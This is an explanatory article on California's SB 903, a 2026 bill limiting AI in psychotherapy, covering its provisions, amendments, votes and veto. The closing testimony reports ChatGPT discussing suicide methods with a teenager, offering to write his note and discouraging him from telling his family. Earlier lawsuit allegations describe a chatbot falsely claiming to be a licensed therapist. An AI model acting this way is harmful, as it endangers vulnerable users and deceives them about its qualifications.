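# California SB 903, the 2026 bill on AI in psychotherapy: its path through the Legislature and its veto

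## What was SB 903, and what did it have to pass to become law?

SB 903 was a California bill that would have limited what artificial intelligence may do in psychotherapy and barred companies from advertising companion chatbots as therapy. State Senator Steve Padilla introduced it on January 21, 2026. Both houses passed it by the end of August, with one recorded vote against it on final passage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 30.

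The bill, titled "Mental health professionals: artificial intelligence", would have added a chapter to the Business and Professions Code, which contains the state's licensing laws for doctors, psychologists and therapists. LegiScan's tracking page, *CA SB903* (2026), lists four other Democrats who joined Padilla on the bill: Senator Susan Rubio and Assembly members Dawn Addis, Josh Lowenthal and Gail Pellerin.

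### The author, the sponsors and the problem they named

Padilla, a Democrat and former mayor of Chula Vista, was elected to the state Senate in 2022. His district in the far south of the state includes Chula Vista and the Imperial Valley. He wrote SB 243, the 2025 law on companion chatbots, and in early 2026 he also introduced a bill to tighten that law and another to impose a four-year ban on the sale of toys with built-in chatbots. SB 903 was modeled on an August 2025 Illinois law on AI in therapy.

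In California, a bill's author is the legislator who carries it, and a sponsor is an outside organization that proposes or backs it. SB 903 started with three sponsors. Two were professional associations, the California Association of Marriage and Family Therapists and the California Psychological Association. The third was the California Behavioral Health Association, whose member agencies employ mental health workers. The National Union of Healthcare Workers had joined them by the first hearings in April. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 903* (2026), a staff report for the full Senate, misnames the union "National United Healthcare Workers". Its list of supporters also marks the state's Board of Psychology as a sponsor and the Psychological Association as an ordinary supporter, apparently by mistake, since the report's first page names the association as a sponsor. All four sponsors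 represent people or agencies that provide mental health care, so they had both expertise and a commercial stake in the bill.

Senator Steve Padilla's office and legislative staff described a shortage of therapists and the use of chatbots to fill it. Padilla's office, in *Senator Padilla Introduces Protections from Dangerous AI Therapy Products*, said nearly one-third of Californians live in areas with too few providers for the number of patients. It named five products that companies were offering as "AI Therapists", including Wysa, TherapistGPT and Abby. Legislative staff added national figures. The Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development's *SB 903* (2026) cites the American Psychological Association's claim that 60% of psychologists could not take new patients. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026) cites a study in which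 nearly half of the respondents with mental health challenges had used a chatbot for psychological support, and most of those found it helpful.

Those numbers don't clearly support a restriction. If people can't find a therapist, a cheap chatbot may be better than nothing, as the Assembly privacy committee's staff acknowledged. They described a small 2017 trial of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, among 70 college students, in which those who used it over two weeks had less depression and anxiety. Woebot used pre-written replies, so the trial is weak evidence about the language models people use now. The case for the bill also depended on the claim that chatbots do the job badly in ways that hurt people. The two professional associations made that claim in a joint letter, arguing that AI tools "cannot reliably identify or respond to crises" or pick up the subtle cues that clinicians learn to detect.

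The committees' most vivid evidence came from two lawsuits. The mother of Sewell Setzer III, a Florida teenager who died by suicide in 2024, sued Character.ai, a company whose users talk with AI-generated characters. She alleged that one of its chatbots had falsely claimed to have been a licensed therapist since 1999. In the second suit, a Texas couple said their autistic son had turned violent toward them after talking with a character presented as a psychologist. These were allegations in pending cases, and both concerned chatbots built for entertainment, unlike those of Woebot and Wysa. The American Psychological Association had cited both suits in a letter to the Federal Trade Commission in late 2024, arguing that the ban on unqualified people calling themselves psychologists should also cover chatbots.

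### What California law already required

The state had partly taken that advice by the time Padilla introduced SB 903. Newsom had signed two laws on the subject in October 2025.

One was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses in ordinary language and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by keeping up a relationship over many conversations. The definition excludes customer-service bots and video-game characters that can talk only about the game. A company that runs a companion chatbot must disclose that the chatbot is artificial wherever a reasonable person might take it for a human. The company must also maintain and publish a protocol for keeping the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and the protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts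 to a crisis line.

If the company knows a user is a minor, it must also tell them they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. From July 1, 2027, companies must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. (One Assembly analysis of SB 903 wrongly gives the date as January 1.) Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

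SB 243 has no rule about therapy. If a chatbot discloses that it is software and its operator maintains a suicide-prevention protocol, the law does not prohibit it from regularly counseling an adult about depression, for any length of time.

The other law, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), is about credentials. California already made it a crime for an unlicensed person to use certain professional titles. AB 489 applies those rules to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses such a title in its advertising or functioning. It also bans any term or phrase implying that a licensed human is providing the AI's care or advice. The state boards that license and discipline each health profession enforce the law. They can seek a court injunction, and each use of a forbidden term counts as a separate violation.

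AB 489 took effect on January 1, 2026, three weeks before Padilla introduced SB 903. The California Board of Psychology interpreted the law fairly broadly in its *Legislative Advisory*, telling psychologists that an AI presenting itself as a licensed person counts as unlicensed practice and that they may not let AI substitute for their own diagnosis or treatment decisions.

SB 243 and AB 489 did not clearly cover products openly advertised as AI therapists. The disclosure rule in SB 243 doesn't apply to them, because nobody would mistake them for humans. Whether AB 489 applies depends on whether a word like "therapy" in the marketing implies that a licensed person provides the service, which the bill's text doesn't settle. Staff of the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee, in *SB 903* (2026), wrote that AB 489 had made it "crystal clear" that the rules on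 titles cover AI, but they also reported concerns that many mental health chatbots were operating in a "legal gray area". The Assembly Committee on Business and Professions' *SB 903* (2026), from June, mentions uncertainty over whether title laws can be enforced against non-human programs, although it explains two pages later that AB 489 had already resolved most of that uncertainty.

The 2025 laws also barely covered the tools that therapists use, such as software that records and transcribes sessions or sorts new patients by urgency. A 2024 law, AB 3030, requires clinics to label AI-written messages about a patient's clinical information, but only if no licensed provider has reviewed them. SB 903 would have set rules for therapists' tools as well.

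The California Hospital Association and the California Medical Association disagreed that there was a gap, telling the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that existing licensing law already prohibits psychotherapy delivered by AI. The state's attorney general had taken a similar position on medicine in a 2025 advisory, saying that only humans can hold a license and that doctors cannot delegate the practice of medicine to AI. If the two associations were right, part of SB 903 would have repeated existing law, though companies were still advertising AI therapists in California.

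### The steps from bill to law

A California bill starts in its author's house, so SB 903 began in the 40-member Senate rather than the 80-member Assembly. According to the California Energy Commission's *Overview of Legislative Process*, the Legislature may not act on any bill except the budget until 30 days after its introduction. For SB 903, the wait ran until February 21.

The Rules Committee then sends the bill to one or more policy committees, which judge its merits. SB 903 had to pass two in each house, one responsible for licensed professions and one for privacy and consumer protection. Before each hearing, staff write a committee analysis, a report that describes the bill, lists its supporters and opponents, and points out problems. At the hearing, the author presents the bill and both sides may testify. To pass, a bill needs a majority of the committee's whole membership, so an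 absence has the same effect as a no vote.

Bills that would cost the state money go next to the appropriations committee, where many of them fail. If the cost reaches a set threshold, the committee generally puts the bill on a holding list called the suspense file. The California Budget & Policy Center's *How California Policies Are Made* gives the threshold as $150,000 in the Assembly and between $50,000 and $150,000 in the Senate, depending on which state fund would pay. Those are small sums for a state government, and hundreds of bills end up on the list. Twice a year, each committee goes through its file in a rapid hearing and announces which bills will move on. The rest go no further that year, and the chairs usually don't explain why.

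Padilla had lost a bill this way in 2025. His SB 579 would have set up a state working group on AI in mental health, but it died on the Senate appropriations committee's suspense file. SB 903 went to the suspense file in both houses. Staff of the Senate Committee on Appropriations, in *SB 903* (2026), had called its cost to the licensing boards unknown but "potentially significant", depending on how many complaints the boards received.

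A bill that passes its committees goes to the floor for a second reading and then a third, when members debate and vote on it. Most bills need a simple majority of all seats, which is 21 votes in the Senate and 41 in the Assembly. New taxes, constitutional amendments and urgency bills, which take effect at once, need two-thirds. SB 903 was none of these, and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses lists its required vote as 21.

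The second house then repeats the sequence of policy committees, the appropriations committee and a floor vote. If it amends the bill, the first house must vote on whether to accept the changes, a step called concurrence. If the first house refuses, three members from each house meet in a conference committee to look for a compromise. The Assembly amended SB 903 three times, on June 8, July 2 and August 21, so the Senate had to vote on it again.

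After concurrence, the Legislature enrolls the bill, which means preparing the final text that both houses have passed, and sends it to the governor. He can sign it, let it become law without his signature, or veto it. Under Article IV of the California Constitution, he vetoes a bill by returning it with his objections to the house where it began, and the Legislature can override him only with a two-thirds vote in each house.

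California has no federal-style "pocket veto," so a bill becomes law if the governor takes no action before his deadline, as the California Department of General Services' *BILLS (AB/SB)* explains. He normally has 12 days, but the constitution, as quoted by Capitol Weekly, sets a different deadline at the end of the two-year session. If the Legislature passes a bill before September 1 of the second year and the governor still has it on or after that date, he must return it by September 30 or it becomes law. SB 903 cleared its last vote on August 31 and reached Newsom on September 9, and he vetoed it on September 30, the last day allowed.

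The vote counts below come from LegiScan. The announcement by Senator Steve Padilla's office, *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, differs only on the Assembly's final vote, which it gave as 71 to 4.

| Date (2026) | Step | Ayes | Noes | Absent or not voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 21 | Introduced in the Senate | – | – | – |
| April 13 | Senate Business, Professions and Economic Development Committee | 11 | 0 | 0 |
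| April 20 | Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| May 4 | Senate Appropriations Committee: placed on suspense file | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| May 14 | Senate Appropriations Committee: passed | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| May 19 | Senate floor | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| June 16 | Assembly Business and Professions Committee | 17 | 0 | 2 |
| July 1 | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 14 | 1 | 0 |
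| August 5 | Assembly Appropriations Committee: placed on suspense file | – | – | – |
| August 13 | Assembly Appropriations Committee: passed | 13 | 0 | 2 |
| August 21 | Assembly floor: suspension of Assembly Rule 69(b)(1) | 55 | 17 | – |
| August 30 | Assembly floor: final passage | 74 | 1 | 4 |
| August 31 | Senate floor: concurrence | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| September 9 | Enrolled and presented to the governor | – | – | – |
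| September 30 | Vetoed | – | – | – |

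## What would the final bill have required?

SB 903 would have created the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, a new chapter of the Business and Professions Code with the same name as the Illinois law. The enrolled bill has eight sections, numbered 4989.80 to 4989.87. Most of its rules concern people and organizations that deliver mental health care, and one concerns companies that advertise companion chatbots as therapists. It is much less clear what the bill would have meant for a company that runs a general chatbot, holds no license and never mentions therapy.

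### The limit to support tasks

Section 4989.83 would have let anyone who "provides or facilitates psychotherapy services" use AI only for administrative or supplementary support, except where section 4989.84 allowed more. The bill defines psychotherapy services as those "provided to diagnose or treat" a person's mental health or substance use disorder. It doesn't define "facilitates", which could cover a telehealth platform or a referral service as well as a clinic.

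Administrative support covers scheduling, reminders, billing, insurance claims, and messages about practical matters that contain no therapeutic advice. Supplementary support is back-office clinical work, including keeping records, writing progress notes, finding referrals, and analyzing data on a patient's progress, as long as a licensed professional reviews the analysis. The bill also has a catch-all for tools that help with documentation, workflow, or anything else that "enhance[s] clinical capacity", provided the professional stays responsible for all clinical decisions and communications.

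Neither kind of support could involve psychotherapeutic communication, the bill's term for an interaction in a clinical or professional setting meant to diagnose or treat a mental health or substance use disorder or concern. Suggesting coping strategies to a patient or working out a treatment plan with them would count, but general wellness education wouldn't. Software used for support tasks could therefore write up a therapy session but not conduct one.

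The exception for section 4989.84 is important because that section would also have allowed AI to do clinical work if a licensed professional reviewed and approved it. For example, a psychologist could have adopted a treatment plan drafted by AI.

The bill lists 18 categories of licensed professional, including psychology trainees and social work interns. A trainee could therefore have approved an AI-written diagnosis, while a family doctor usually couldn't have. The only physicians on the list are those who devote a substantial part of their time to psychiatry, or whose patient reasonably believes that they do.

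### Consent to recording, and the AI note-taker

Before using AI to record or transcribe a therapy session, a provider would have had to tell the patient about the AI and its specific purpose, and then get the patient's consent. The same rule would have applied to recording an assessment of whether someone needs therapy, which the bill calls triage or screening. A patient could have refused without giving up any rights to care, and could have withdrawn consent later.

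Consent would have had to be a clear, affirmative act. It could be spoken, but the provider had to document it in the record. Consent would not have included closing, muting, pausing or hovering over something on a screen, an agreement the provider obtained by deception, or acceptance of broad terms of use that mixed a description of AI with matters unrelated to medical privacy. An April draft was stricter. It ruled out terms that mixed a description of AI with any unrelated information, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (May 2026). The final wording seems to let a clinic put the AI consent in its ordinary medical privacy form.

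The California Board of Behavioral Sciences licenses family therapists, clinical social workers and counselors. In its *Bill Analysis* (2026), the board's staff recommended requiring written consent, which gives a licensing board something to check when a patient complains. The final bill still allowed spoken consent.

For example, a therapist who uses an AI note-taker might tell her client at the start of a session that software will transcribe the conversation to draft her progress notes. If the client agreed and the therapist wrote that down, the transcript would have been lawful under the bill, and the notes would have counted as supplementary support.

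The bill would have required a professional to review AI analysis of patient data but not AI-drafted progress notes, as the California Board of Behavioral Sciences pointed out. However, section 4989.84 would have required the professional's approval if the draft included a diagnosis, a treatment plan, or a statement about the client's mood that the software had inferred from the client's voice. Progress notes often contain such things, so it would have been unwise to file them unread.

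The consent rule had a larger gap, because it would have applied only to recording and transcribing. A therapist who typed her recollections of a session into a chatbot and asked it to write the notes wouldn't have needed the client's permission. The Board of Behavioral Sciences had already received a complaint about a therapist who used AI to write notes after the client had declined. SB 903 would have helped that client only if the software had recorded or transcribed the session.

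Section 4989.83 would have required providers to get consent only for recording or transcribing the triage or screening of a person. In the digest at the top of the bill, the Legislative Counsel described the rule more broadly, as requiring consent for any use of AI to triage or screen someone. A court would have followed the section rather than the digest.

### Five acts that needed a professional's approval

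Section 4989.84(b) lists what AI could not do without review and approval by a licensed professional, when someone uses it in connection with psychotherapy services or with triage or screening:

- make therapeutic decisions
- interact directly with patients in any form of psychotherapeutic communication
- produce diagnoses, treatment plans, assessment results or recommendations for therapy
- detect a patient's emotions or state of mind
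- carry out triage or screening

The bill doesn't explain what review and approval involves. A professional might have to approve each output, or could approve a tool once and let it run. A later subsection refers to "prior review and approval", which suggests that the professional must act before the output has any effect. That would work for a diagnosis or a treatment plan, but in a live conversation the professional would have to read every message before the patient sees it, which would remove most of the reason to use a chatbot.

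A tool could talk to patients without a professional's approval only if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved or cleared it for that use and it complied with HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. This exception covered only direct interaction, so if an FDA-cleared chatbot also diagnosed patients or judged how urgently they needed care, a professional would still have to approve those judgments.

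Earlier drafts had broader exceptions. One exempted every FDA-cleared tool from the whole act, until staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that this exemption "swallows" the narrower one for chatbots. The April draft accepted tools that were merely consistent with FDA guidance on low-risk wellness products or clinical support software. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses still described the exception that way in October, after the veto.

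The difference is large because FDA permission is hard to get. In 2025, Woebot closed its consumer app, which had about 1.5 million users. The privacy committee's staff attributed the closure partly to problems with the FDA's marketing requirements and partly to competition from language models such as ChatGPT.

Section 4989.84(e), which the Assembly added in August, lists three uses that need no prior approval. AI could advise someone who has expressed serious mental health concerns to discuss their need for therapy with a licensed professional. It could give a standardized screening questionnaire, score it by the questionnaire's own rules, and send the result to a licensed professional. It could also handle appointments and practical information about a visit. The list does not include referrals to crisis lines, although SB 243 requires companion chatbot operators to refer suicidal users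 to one. A court is unlikely to conclude that SB 903 banned what SB 243 requires, but the drafters could have removed the doubt by adding these referrals to the list.

### The depression questionnaire

Under the final bill, a clinic could have used an app to give each new patient a depression questionnaire, add up the answers and send the score to a psychologist. Nobody would have had to approve this in advance. The clinic also wouldn't have needed consent to record the answers, because the permission in section 4989.84(e) would have overridden everything else in the act.

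Then the software sorts the forty people on the waiting list so that those with the worst scores get the first appointments. This uses the scores to decide how urgently people need therapy. The permission excludes that use, which clearly meets the definition of triage or screening, so a licensed professional would have to review and approve the ranking. In Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), Azra Bihorac makes the same distinction between scoring the questionnaire, which AI could do, and interpreting the result, which required professional judgment.

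In practice, the line between scoring and assessment is not always clear. Many questionnaires sort total scores into bands such as "moderate" and "severe". Reporting the band could be part of standardized scoring, or it could be an assessment of the patient's condition, which the permission excludes. The subsection also forbids the tool from using a score to "inform" any decision about the patient's condition or need for therapy. Taken literally, this would defeat the purpose of permitting scoring, because clinics send scores to psychologists to inform their decisions.

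The approval rule would also have caused delays. If a patient's answers at midnight suggested a crisis, the software could have urged him to talk to a professional, provided he had expressed serious concerns, but it couldn't have moved him up the list until a professional approved. In June, when the draft banned AI triage outright, staff of the Assembly Committee on Business and Professions warned that it might stop clinics from using AI to prioritize patients in crisis. The final bill partly addressed that concern by allowing triage with approval, though Governor Newsom still objected that it required direct approval of "routine screening determinations".

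The rule would have been hardest on primary care. A family practice that screens patients for depression and decides whom to refer for therapy is arguably conducting triage or screening. If it had no psychiatrist, therapist or other listed professional, nobody there could have approved the AI's ranking or received its score under section 4989.84(e), which required the score to go to a licensed professional as defined in the bill.

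### Clinicians, employers and the faulty tool

A licensed professional who used AI would have been responsible for using it in a clinically appropriate way that complied with the act, and for making sure that the people she supervised did the same. An employer that required or authorized an AI tool would have had to deploy it lawfully and direct its staff to use it lawfully. Because these duties overlapped, a therapist and her clinic could both have been at fault over the same session.

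The August amendments added some protection for therapists. If an employer had expressly or effectively required a therapist to use a tool, a board could not have disciplined her under the act for a violation that resulted "solely" from a feature of the tool outside her control. Her use of the tool would not itself have counted as a cause of the violation.

A clinic might require its therapists to use software that records every session and can't be turned off. If the software recorded a client who had refused consent, the clinic would have broken the consent rule. The therapist would be protected, because the protection expressly covers a function that prevents her from complying. If she had never asked for the client's consent, she would be partly responsible for the violation.

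Other faults would be harder to assign. If the software puts a wrong diagnosis in a patient's file before the therapist can see it, the fault lies in the tool. If she had a chance to correct it but signed without reading, the violation no longer results solely from the tool. The phrase "effectively required" would also cause disputes. A clinic could call its software optional but set a caseload that nobody could manage without it. That sounds like a requirement, but a therapist would have to prove it. If the clinic had only authorized the software, she would have no protection, although the clinic would still have its own duties.

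The protection covered only discipline under the act, so a board could still have used other licensing law against a careless therapist. It also would not have helped a therapist whose employer punished her for refusing to use the tool. Bihorac raises a related worry about the laws Newsom did sign, that naming the clinician as the one who exercises judgment does little to help her resist a system her institution has bought and wants everyone to use.

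### Data and exemptions

Section 4989.85 would have required anyone using AI in psychotherapy records to comply with the Confidentiality of Medical Information Act, California's medical privacy law. It would also have barred companies from sharing, selling, storing or training models on data from psychotherapy "in a manner inconsistent with any applicable law", so this ban would have covered only what was already unlawful. The Medical Board of California's August *Legislative Analysis* (2026) leaves out that qualification and describes a flat ban. It also explains that the privacy law already applies to businesses that offer health software to consumers, including mobile apps, and generally stops them from selling medical information or using it for marketing without the patient's authorization. The section's main effect would have been to let the licensing boards go to court over such breaches.

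Section 4989.87 exempts five things from the whole act:

- **Religious counseling**, if clergy or other religious leaders provide it as part of their religious duties, it is explicitly faith-based, and nobody presents it as clinical care.
- **Peer support** from people who have themselves lived through mental illness or addiction, so a chatbot couldn't qualify.
- **Self-help materials and educational resources** that are available to the public and don't purport to offer psychotherapy.
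- **AI used solely for training or simulation**, such as a simulated patient for students.
- **Research** by academic or nonprofit institutions that follows the applicable ethics and privacy rules. A company testing its own product on patients would not be exempt unless it did so through such an institution.

App makers would have relied on the exemption for self-help materials, but its limits are vague. The Board of Behavioral Sciences had asked about apps that give patients between-session exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy, a common treatment that works on habits of thought. Its staff concluded that the bill didn't address these apps unless they counted as self-help materials. A digital workbook presumably would count, but it is unclear whether a chatbot that adapts the exercises to each user's answers would.

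### The app sold as an "AI therapist"

Section 4989.84(a) would have banned advertising or otherwise purporting to offer psychotherapy services through companion chatbots, as SB 243 defines them. Claiming that the chatbot is a therapist, or that it provides therapy, would have been enough to violate the ban. A company that sold a conversational app as "your AI therapist" would clearly have violated it, even if the company satisfied SB 243 by disclosing that the therapist was software.

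The company's best defense would be that its app can't meet a user's social needs and so isn't a companion chatbot. That might work for a program that leads users through fixed exercises, but it would be a weak argument for one that chats freely and remembers the user from week to week. Even if the defense succeeded, the company would still violate the rule limiting AI to support tasks, because it told its customers that it provides therapy.

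The advertising ban has no exception for FDA-cleared tools. If the FDA cleared a companion chatbot to treat depression, the chatbot could talk to patients without a therapist's approval, but its maker would break the law by advertising it as therapy.

The simplest way for a company to avoid the prohibition would be to change its marketing. Senator Steve Padilla's office announced that the bill would stop AI from "providing or advertising" therapy, and the April draft forbade anyone to provide psychotherapy unless a licensed professional conducted it. The final subsection, however, covers only advertising therapy or purporting to offer it. A company that renamed its AI therapist a "wellness companion" and dropped every claim about therapy would no longer violate the subsection, and its legal position would start to resemble that of a general chatbot.

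### A general chatbot and a user who wants comfort

A woman at home might tell a general chatbot that she has felt worthless since a breakup and ask it to comfort her. If it replied with sympathy, the company would very probably not have broken any of the final bill's rules. The exchange would have looked rather like psychotherapeutic communication under the April draft, which defined the term to include offering emotional support, reassurance or empathy to someone in distress. Later amendments removed that language. The final definition covered only communication meant to diagnose or treat a disorder or concern in a clinical or professional setting, and her home is not such a setting.

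Now suppose she asks whether she is depressed. The chatbot goes through her symptoms, concludes that she probably is, and gives her a six-week program of exercises. A human therapist who did this would be diagnosing and treating her. Is the company providing psychotherapy services?

There are good reasons to think the bill would not have covered a general-purpose chatbot. The definition covers services "provided to diagnose or treat", which suggests that the provider's purpose matters, and the company offers its chatbot for everything from recipes to computer code. The rest of the bill is also written for clinical practice. Administrative and supplementary support both mean helping a licensed professional, and the licensing boards would have been responsible for enforcement.

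But the definition of psychotherapy services, unlike that of psychotherapeutic communication, isn't limited to clinical or professional settings. The rules apply to any "individual, corporation, or entity", with or without a license. The purpose section lists "unregulated artificial intelligence systems" among the unqualified providers that the act should protect consumers from. In July, the Assembly privacy committee had the provision limiting AI to support tasks rewritten. Its staff explained that the earlier wording implied that "entirely delegating psychotherapy to AI" was unrestricted. The permission to tell people to see a professional also suggests that the drafters thought such advice might otherwise be illegal, though they may have been thinking of clinics' intake software.

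If this broader reading is right, the company could use AI only for support tasks, and it would have no licensed professional to approve anything more. It would also have to stop its chatbot from diagnosing or treating anyone in California. Newsom read the definition broadly, and its breadth became his other main objection.

The narrower reading fits the bill's wording better when a company neither designs nor markets its chatbot for mental health. It fits less well if the company knows that many people use the chatbot as a therapist and trains it to do that job well, but keeps the word "therapy" out of its advertising. The bill has no test for telling these companies apart. Existing law raises a similar problem. The Medical Board of California says that AI may not practice medicine, which includes diagnosing and treating patients. If applied strictly, that rule would also apply to a chatbot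 that tells a user she is probably depressed.

### Enforcement

Violations would have gone to the "appropriate" licensing board or enforcement agency. The board could have asked a court for an injunction or restraining order, written regulations, and used any other remedy it already had. The bill set no fines of its own and, unlike SB 243, gave injured people no right to sue. The boards' existing fines are small for a technology company. The Board of Behavioral Sciences, for example, can fine someone up to $5,000 for unlicensed practice.

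It was also hard to tell which board was the appropriate one. Several boards license people who practice psychotherapy, including the Medical Board, the Board of Psychology, the Board of Behavioral Sciences and the Board of Registered Nursing. If a chatbot offered treatment without claiming to be a psychologist or a counselor, it was uncertain which of them, if any, would handle the complaint. The Board of Behavioral Sciences raised this problem in May. In its August analysis, it noted that the problem remained and that nobody clearly had jurisdiction over employers either. The final bill would have let the director of the Department of Consumer Affairs, which contains the boards, choose one when jurisdiction was unclear.

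The chosen board would still have needed staff and money to enforce the bill. The Board of Behavioral Sciences expected about 150 more complaints a year against its own licensees and asked for one half-time analyst to handle them. It couldn't estimate how much work employers and unlicensed companies would add. The Medical Board expected only minor costs unless it had to seek an injunction, the bill's main remedy against unlicensed companies, which it said could bring "major litigation costs".

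## How did the bill pass the Senate without a vote against it?

At the Senate hearing on April 20, even SB 903's opponents agreed that companies should not advertise AI as a replacement for licensed professionals. They objected mainly to the limits on tools that clinicians use, which Padilla was still negotiating with them. Several senators supported the bill in committee because they expected him to fix the details later. He did not amend it again in the Senate, so the text that passed on May 19 still had the problems that staff and opponents pointed out in April.

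### The January text

Padilla's first version of the bill banned more than the version Newsom vetoed. The January text prohibited anyone from providing, advertising or otherwise offering therapy or psychotherapy to the public in California unless a licensed professional conducted it. This expressly included therapy through "internet-based artificial intelligence". A company whose chatbot treated people for depression would have broken this rule even if it never used the word "therapy".

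Licensed professionals could use AI for administrative and supplementary support, but AI could not make independent therapeutic decisions or detect a client's emotions or mental state. It could draft recommendations and treatment plans only if the professional reviewed and approved them. It could hold therapeutic conversations with clients only if the product had FDA approval and complied with HIPAA.

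Under the bill, a professional who wanted AI to record or transcribe a session would have had to tell the client in writing and get written consent. The law firm Reed Smith told its own clients that this would require a separate consent form.

The January text was also the only version with fines of its own. It would have let the Department of Consumer Affairs investigate suspected violations and fine a person or company up to $10,000 for each one, depending on the harm and the circumstances. Anyone facing a fine could have asked for a hearing first. The department's order would have had the force of a court judgment, with payment due within 60 days of the order. The text had no rule for counting violations. If each user had counted as a separate violation, a chatbot with 1,000 users in California could have cost its maker up to $10 million.

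### The Illinois model

Padilla openly took the idea from Illinois. In his fact sheet, which the Medical Board of California quotes in its May analysis, he described the Illinois law and wrote that California "must build on this model".

The Medical Board's analysis quotes a December 2025 article in *JMIR Mental Health* by Szoke, Pridgen and Held, who describe the Illinois law as the first state statute to define and regulate the use of AI in psychotherapy. The law sets boundaries for administrative support, supplementary support and therapeutic communication, the same three categories used in the January text of SB 903. Senator Steve Padilla's office summarized the Illinois law as limiting clinicians' use of AI and prohibiting chatbots from providing therapy, which also fairly describes his own first draft.

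Szoke and colleagues thought the Illinois law left it unclear whether therapeutic communication included AI summaries of sessions, educational material about mental health, or software that flags patients at risk. Padilla's draft addressed some of this by listing therapy notes as supplementary support and exempting public educational resources. It had no specific rule on flagging patients at risk, but its ban on detecting mental states would probably have prevented it.

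Padilla used Illinois's law as a template for SB 903, but there was almost no evidence of that law's effects. It was less than six months old when he introduced the bill, and the Medical Board asked for any reports or studies of its effects. Staff of the Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development repeated the request in their analysis and cited no such study.

### The April 7 amendments

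Padilla rewrote much of the bill six days before its first hearing.

| Subject | January 21 text | April 7 text |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | "Therapy or psychotherapy" | "Psychotherapy" |
| Licensed professional | Anyone with a state license to provide therapy, plus addiction counselors | Anyone the Evidence Code counts as a psychotherapist, including supervised trainees |
| Who must obey the limits on AI | Licensed professionals | Any person or company that provides psychotherapy or conducts triage |
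| Triage or screening | No rule | AI may record it with consent but may not assess the patient |
| Consent to recording | Written | Written or spoken, and documented |
| AI that talks to patients | Needs FDA approval | Must be consistent with FDA guidance on low-risk wellness products or clinical support software |
| Psychotherapy data | General duty of confidentiality | No company may share, sell or store it, or train models on it |
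| Enforcement | Department of Consumer Affairs, with fines of up to $10,000 | Licensing boards, with injunctions and their existing powers |

The change from "therapy" to "psychotherapy" made little difference because the definition still covered any service that would "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental health or substance use disorder condition. Staff of the Medical Board of California thought this was broad enough to include prescribing medication. They suggested the American Psychological Association's definition, which is limited to psychological services that work mainly through communication and interaction. Padilla didn't adopt it, and Newsom later gave the breadth of the bill's definition as one of his reasons for the veto.

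The amendments changed the definition of a licensed professional. They added trainees, who don't yet have a license, and removed addiction counselors. They also removed a catch-all for any other professional authorized to provide therapy, and named psychiatrists and school psychologists, whom the catch-all had probably covered in the January text.

The April text still reserved psychotherapy services, including treatment for substance use disorders, for licensed professionals. Read literally, it would have stopped many addiction counselors from offering treatment even if they never used AI. This was presumably a drafting mistake. The California Consortium of Addiction Programs and Professionals supported the bill anyway, and in June Padilla narrowed the ban to advertising, which resolved the problem.

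One section of the bill let a clinic use AI to record or transcribe triage if the patient consented. Another prohibited AI from assessing symptoms to decide how urgently someone needed psychotherapy or what kind. Staff of the Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development wrote that it was unclear whether a professional could use AI during triage at all. The two sections can be read as consistent, since a nurse could interview the patient while software transcribed the conversation. But on that reading, the bill would have banned intake software that matches patients to care. The telehealth company Teladoc Health said such software had been in use for years.

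The new FDA wording allowed ordinary wellness apps but no longer mentioned products that the FDA had approved. ATA Action, a telehealth trade group, complained that clinicians might no longer be able to prescribe digital treatments that the agency had cleared.

The change in enforcement was a concession to the bill's critics. In a letter that the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee quotes, the California Medical Association and the California Hospital Association thanked Padilla for that change and for loosening the consent rule. They still opposed the bill unless he amended it further.

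The concession weakened SB 903 most against the companies the bill was supposed to stop. A licensing board can threaten to take away a therapist's license, but the maker of an AI therapist doesn't have one. Practicing medicine without a license was already a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in jail, but a prosecutor would have to bring and win a case. The January text would have let the department fine the company directly.

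### The first hearing

The Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development passed the bill 11–0 on April 13, with three Republicans voting for it. Citizen Portal, a website that publishes machine-written summaries of public meetings, reported that members mostly asked whether using AI for note-taking and patient check-ins would stay legal. According to the site, Padilla's side answered that clinicians could still use AI for administrative work and notes, with notice and consent. The April text did allow AI to prepare progress notes. It was less clear whether it allowed check-ins, because asking a patient how she has been feeling could count as psychotherapeutic communication.

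According to the same summary, the California Medical Association's witness, Dr. Karthik Sarma, asked for narrower definitions and protection for research. Padilla and the opponents agreed to continue negotiating.

### A mother's testimony

The privacy committee heard the bill a week later. According to CalMatters' transcript, *Senate Standing Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection* (2026), the main witnesses had two minutes each, but the chair, Christopher Cabaldon, let Maria Raine speak longer.

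Raine is a licensed clinical social worker whose 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide in April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT. She told the senators that Adam had expressed suicidal thoughts to the chatbot for more than a month, and that it had discussed methods with him and offered to write a suicide note. She said that when he wanted his family to notice what he was planning so that someone would stop him, ChatGPT discouraged him, saying his friends and family wouldn't understand. By her account, it mentioned suicide almost 1,300 times, about six times as often as Adam did.

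In her own work, she said, she screens clients for suicide risk before every session and has a legal duty to intervene if one discloses a plan. ChatGPT alerted nobody. She told the senators she believed a person in its place would have saved Adam's life.

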